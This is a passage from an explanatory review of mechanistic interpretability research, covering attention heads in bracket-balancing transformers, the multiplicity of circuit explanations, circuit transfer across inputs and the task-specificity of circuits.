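| (()), training | balanced | balanced | balanced |
| )(((, training | unbalanced | unbalanced | unbalanced |
| ((((, training | unbalanced | unbalanced | balanced |
| (()))(, unfamiliar | balanced | unbalanced | balanced |
| ))((, unfamiliar | balanced | unbalanced | unbalanced |

All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on strings like those in training. On unfamiliar strings, 66 networks always followed the counting rule, and 61 of these had only one layer. Another 18 one-layer networks judged the unfamiliar strings by their first bracket alone, a rule they could not have been using on familiar ones. Only 28 networks gave the nesting rule's answer on at least 90% of the unfamiliar strings. Changing only the starting weights, or only the order of the training data, could change a network's score by more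 than 90 percentage points.

These networks must contain different mechanisms, because they give different answers. Their accuracy on familiar strings gave no hint of it.

### Predicting the rule from attention

Li and colleagues labeled the heads by their attention from the end marker, where the network predicts the class. They call a position a violation if more brackets have closed than opened by that point. In "(()))(", only the fifth bracket is a violation. A head tracks violations on a string if it attends more to every violation than to any other position, or less to every violation than to any other position. It counts as a hierarchical head if it does this on at least 80% of the strings that contain both violations and other positions.

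Almost all hierarchical heads were of two types:

- Violation-detecting heads always give violations more attention.
- Sign-matching heads give violations more attention only if the last bracket is itself a violation. Otherwise they favour the other positions.

On ")(((", a violation-detecting head attends more to the first bracket, while a sign-matching head attends more to the other three. The unfamiliar strings all have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so their last bracket is never a violation. A sign-matching head that follows the same pattern on these strings therefore gives the violations *less* attention.

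Li and colleagues tested whether a network with at least one hierarchical head on familiar strings would follow the nesting rule on unfamiliar ones. They used the 180 networks with two or three layers and counted a network as nesting if it gave the nesting answer more than half the time. Predictions of nesting were right in 96% of cases and identified 68% of the nesting networks. The remaining nesting networks may have used nearly uniform attention, which Wen and colleagues proved can be enough for this type of task.

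The 96% is less impressive because some training settings almost always lead to nesting. Every two-layer network trained with the strongest weight decay, a penalty on large weights, learned it. A predictor using only depth, width and weight decay reached an AUC of 0.95 on randomly chosen held-out networks, compared with 0.85 for one using the attention heads. But when the held-out networks had a combination of depth and weight decay that was missing from the predictor's training data, its AUC fell to 0.54, about chance, while the heads still reached 0.73. Attention is therefore most useful for predicting how a network trained with new settings will behave.

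### What happened when the patterns were removed

Li and colleagues then replaced every attention pattern with a uniform one, in all heads at once. Networks with violation-detecting heads then followed the nesting rule less often, as expected if those heads help apply it, but networks with sign-matching heads followed it more often. Doing this to one head at a time had weaker effects in the same directions. Replacing the patterns with their averages gave the same result as making them uniform.

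The opposite effects appeared when the researchers labelled heads by their attention on the unfamiliar strings. When they labelled heads on familiar strings, as they had for the prediction, ablation tended to reduce nesting for both types, which complicates the comparison. A quarter of the sign-matching heads changed behaviour between the two sets and consistently favoured violations on the unfamiliar one. Heads labelled on unfamiliar strings also predict nesting, with 94% of positive predictions correct, so the main conclusion still holds that a pattern can predict a behaviour without producing it, and can even work against it.

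The architecture suggests how this is possible, since no network had a hierarchical head in its first layer. A later head can track violations only if earlier components have already computed something like the running balance. Like a successful probe, the head's pattern is evidence that this information is present, but it doesn't show that the head does anything useful with it. On the unfamiliar strings, a sign-matching head gives little weight to the positions that show the string is unbalanced, and uniform attention would give them more. This could explain why flattening helps, although Li and colleagues leave the cause open.

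The choice of test strings also affected the ablation results. Uniform attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on familiar and unfamiliar strings had a correlation of 0.24. Someone who tested only familiar strings would have concluded that the attention patterns hardly matter.

A second task gave weaker results. Li and colleagues examined 79 language models that turn statements into questions. The training sentences fit both the grammatical rule, which moves the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, and a simpler rule that moves the first auxiliary. Some models had an early head that attended strongly to the main auxiliary, and these models followed the grammatical rule more often on new sentences. The head was only a modest predictor, though, since the published figures imply that about 67% of all the models followed the rule, compared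 with 76% of those with the head. Ablating the heads changed the models' preference for the rule by less than one percentage point on average.

### How many explanations fit one network

Models trained on the same task can use different mechanisms, and even a single network can have many explanations that pass the same tests. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) counted these explanations in a network small enough to search exhaustively. The network, which is not a transformer, has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. It computes XOR, which is true when exactly one input is true.

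Researchers first ran every possible part of the network, or circuit, with everything else deleted. Of these circuits, 85 gave the right answer on all inputs. The researchers then found an average of 536 ways to label the neurons in each of those 85 circuits as logic gates, or about 45,500 labellings in total.

There are so many labels because the same neuron can be read as computing different functions. Suppose a neuron's activation is the sum of the two inputs, so it is 0 when both are false, 1 when one is true and 2 when both are. The neuron computes OR if an experimenter counts values above 0.5 as "true", and AND if the cutoff is 1.5. Either label can be part of a consistent explanation if suitable labels exist for the later neurons.

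Starting from an algorithm did not yield a single explanation either. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to match one or the other to the network's neurons. In every case, copying the matched values between runs changed the output exactly as the algorithm predicted, so even perfect patching results could not single out one algorithm.

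The median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates.

These counts exaggerate the disagreement. The circuits need not be minimal, so adding a harmless connection to a working circuit can produce one that is counted separately. XOR also has only four input combinations, so few cases could rule out an explanation. Finally, the network performs the same calculations however an experimenter labels them, so the OR and AND labels above describe the same activations and are not evidence of two mechanisms.

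Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers can accept several explanations if they only want to predict or control a network. They argue that finding a unique explanation requires stricter criteria, such as accounting for every internal state and justifying each component left out. In their experiments, choosing the smallest circuit was not enough to identify a unique explanation.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two networks use the same algorithm without having to choose a description of it. Their method alters components outside a network's circuit to create variants that should still use its algorithm, then compares internal vectors. The score is near 0 if the variants are reliably closer to the original than the second network is, and near 1 if the variants and the second network can't be distinguished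 by closeness.

One study tested a similarity score on 600 transformers that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. The networks followed six known algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. The average was 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the score also reflected how closely related the algorithms were. For an ordinary network, though, the method needs a circuit to determine which components it may alter, and that choice may not be unique.

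### Circuits that change with the inputs

Several studies from 2026 tested whether circuits found on different inputs reflect different mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues had five language models copy sequences of random words and searched for circuits separately on rare and common words. In the largest model, two circuits from the same frequency band shared 38.5% of their combined connections, and two from different bands shared 36.6%, so most of the variation came from repeating the search. Connections found for only one band improved accuracy on the other bands 81% to 97% as much as on their own.

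To check that their method could detect a real difference, they trained small four-layer transformers on two rules. A cue at the start indicated whether to copy a symbol from the prompt or recall one from a memorized table. In six networks, ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and recall on MLP layers. The circuits for the two rules shared 21% of their connections, compared with 79% for circuits from repeated searches on one rule, and connections specific to one rule didn't help with the other. This is good evidence that the method detects large differences, but weaker evidence that it detects subtle ones, since these rules relied on different types of component.

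In another of their tests, copying the residual stream at the final position between frequency bands transferred the answer in at least 94% of cases in the four larger models. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the patches were in late layers, where the stream may already contain the finished answer. Copying a finished answer would succeed even if the model had computed it in two different ways.

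*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reported, by contrast, that circuits found on one variant of a task often failed on another that differed in features such as sentence structure. The paper treats failure in both directions as the strongest evidence for separate mechanisms. Overlap between circuits was a poor guide to whether they transferred, with a median of 0.45 for pairs that failed in both directions and 0.54 for pairs that worked in both.

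When circuits fail to transfer between two sets of inputs in only one direction, the failure is easier to explain without a second mechanism. In the largest model that Bayat Makou and colleagues studied, circuits found on rare words reached 92.1% accuracy on common words, but circuits found on common words reached only 71.7% on rare words. The rare-word circuits were larger, so the common-word circuits may have left out connections that the model needs for harder inputs.

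### Circuits that change with the analysis

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) varied the analysis while keeping the model, GPT-2 small, and the John and Mary task fixed. It tested 15,840 combinations of settings, all from published software, and about half produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of its connections. The most common result placed the behaviour mainly in early layers, and the next most common placed it in late ones.

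Mahale argues that the circuits do not all describe one mechanism, because they got different examples right. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.015, where 0 is chance. But a third of the circuits had only ten of the model's 32,491 connections, and the smallest were right about 51% of the time, roughly chance for a choice between two names. Circuits with chance accuracy will agree only by chance, even if they are fragments of the same mechanism. Larger circuits were up to 95% accurate, but a low kappa among them shows only that they fail on different examples, which is not evidence that they use different mechanisms when they succeed. The study establishes that these circuits are not interchangeable and that one analysis is not enough, but it leaves open whether GPT-2 has several mechanisms for the task.

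Small groups of neurons can also look like alternative mechanisms when their effects merely add up. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked three language models questions with an intermediate step, such as the capital of the country that has the Eiffel Tower. Patching in the activations of 12 selected neurons from a run on the question about the country often changed the preferred answer from "Paris" to "France". Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the answer, two non-overlapping subsets could each change it alone.

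Two separate subsets of neurons could each reverse the model's choice in 13 of 15 cases where the right answer's logit led by a small margin, but in only 4 of 13 where it led by a large one. The same pattern would appear if the neurons' effects simply added together. Suppose each of 12 neurons moves the logit difference by 1. If the right answer leads by 4, any five neurons reverse the choice, and the group contains two separate sets of five. If it leads by 7, reversal takes eight neurons, and any two sets of eight overlap. The effects in these models were close to additive, so separate subsets need not be separate mechanisms.

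### Is the circuit specific to the task?

A circuit can be stable across inputs because the model uses it for every task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compared circuits for six tasks in five language models. When the circuits consisted of attention heads and whole MLP layers, a median of 88.6% of each example's circuit recurred in at least half of the examples. Yet removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. For circuits made of single neurons, that difference was 29.4 points, but only 3.9% of each example's circuit recurred that often.

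The search method also had a large influence on the circuits found. Two methods applied to the same task gave component circuits with an overlap of 0.23, while one of those methods applied to two different tasks gave an overlap of 0.56. Some overlap is unavoidable in a small classifier. For example, any two sets of seven components out of ten share at least four.

Yavuz found a group of 12 neurons that passed most of the usual checks but weren't specific to any question. Setting them to zero reduced a model's preference for the correct capital city by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The result also held for rephrased and new questions. But replacing the neurons' values with those from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing, because the values were nearly the same for every question. The model needed the neurons' constant contribution, as the toy classifier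 needs position 1, but there was no sign that they carried information about a particular city.
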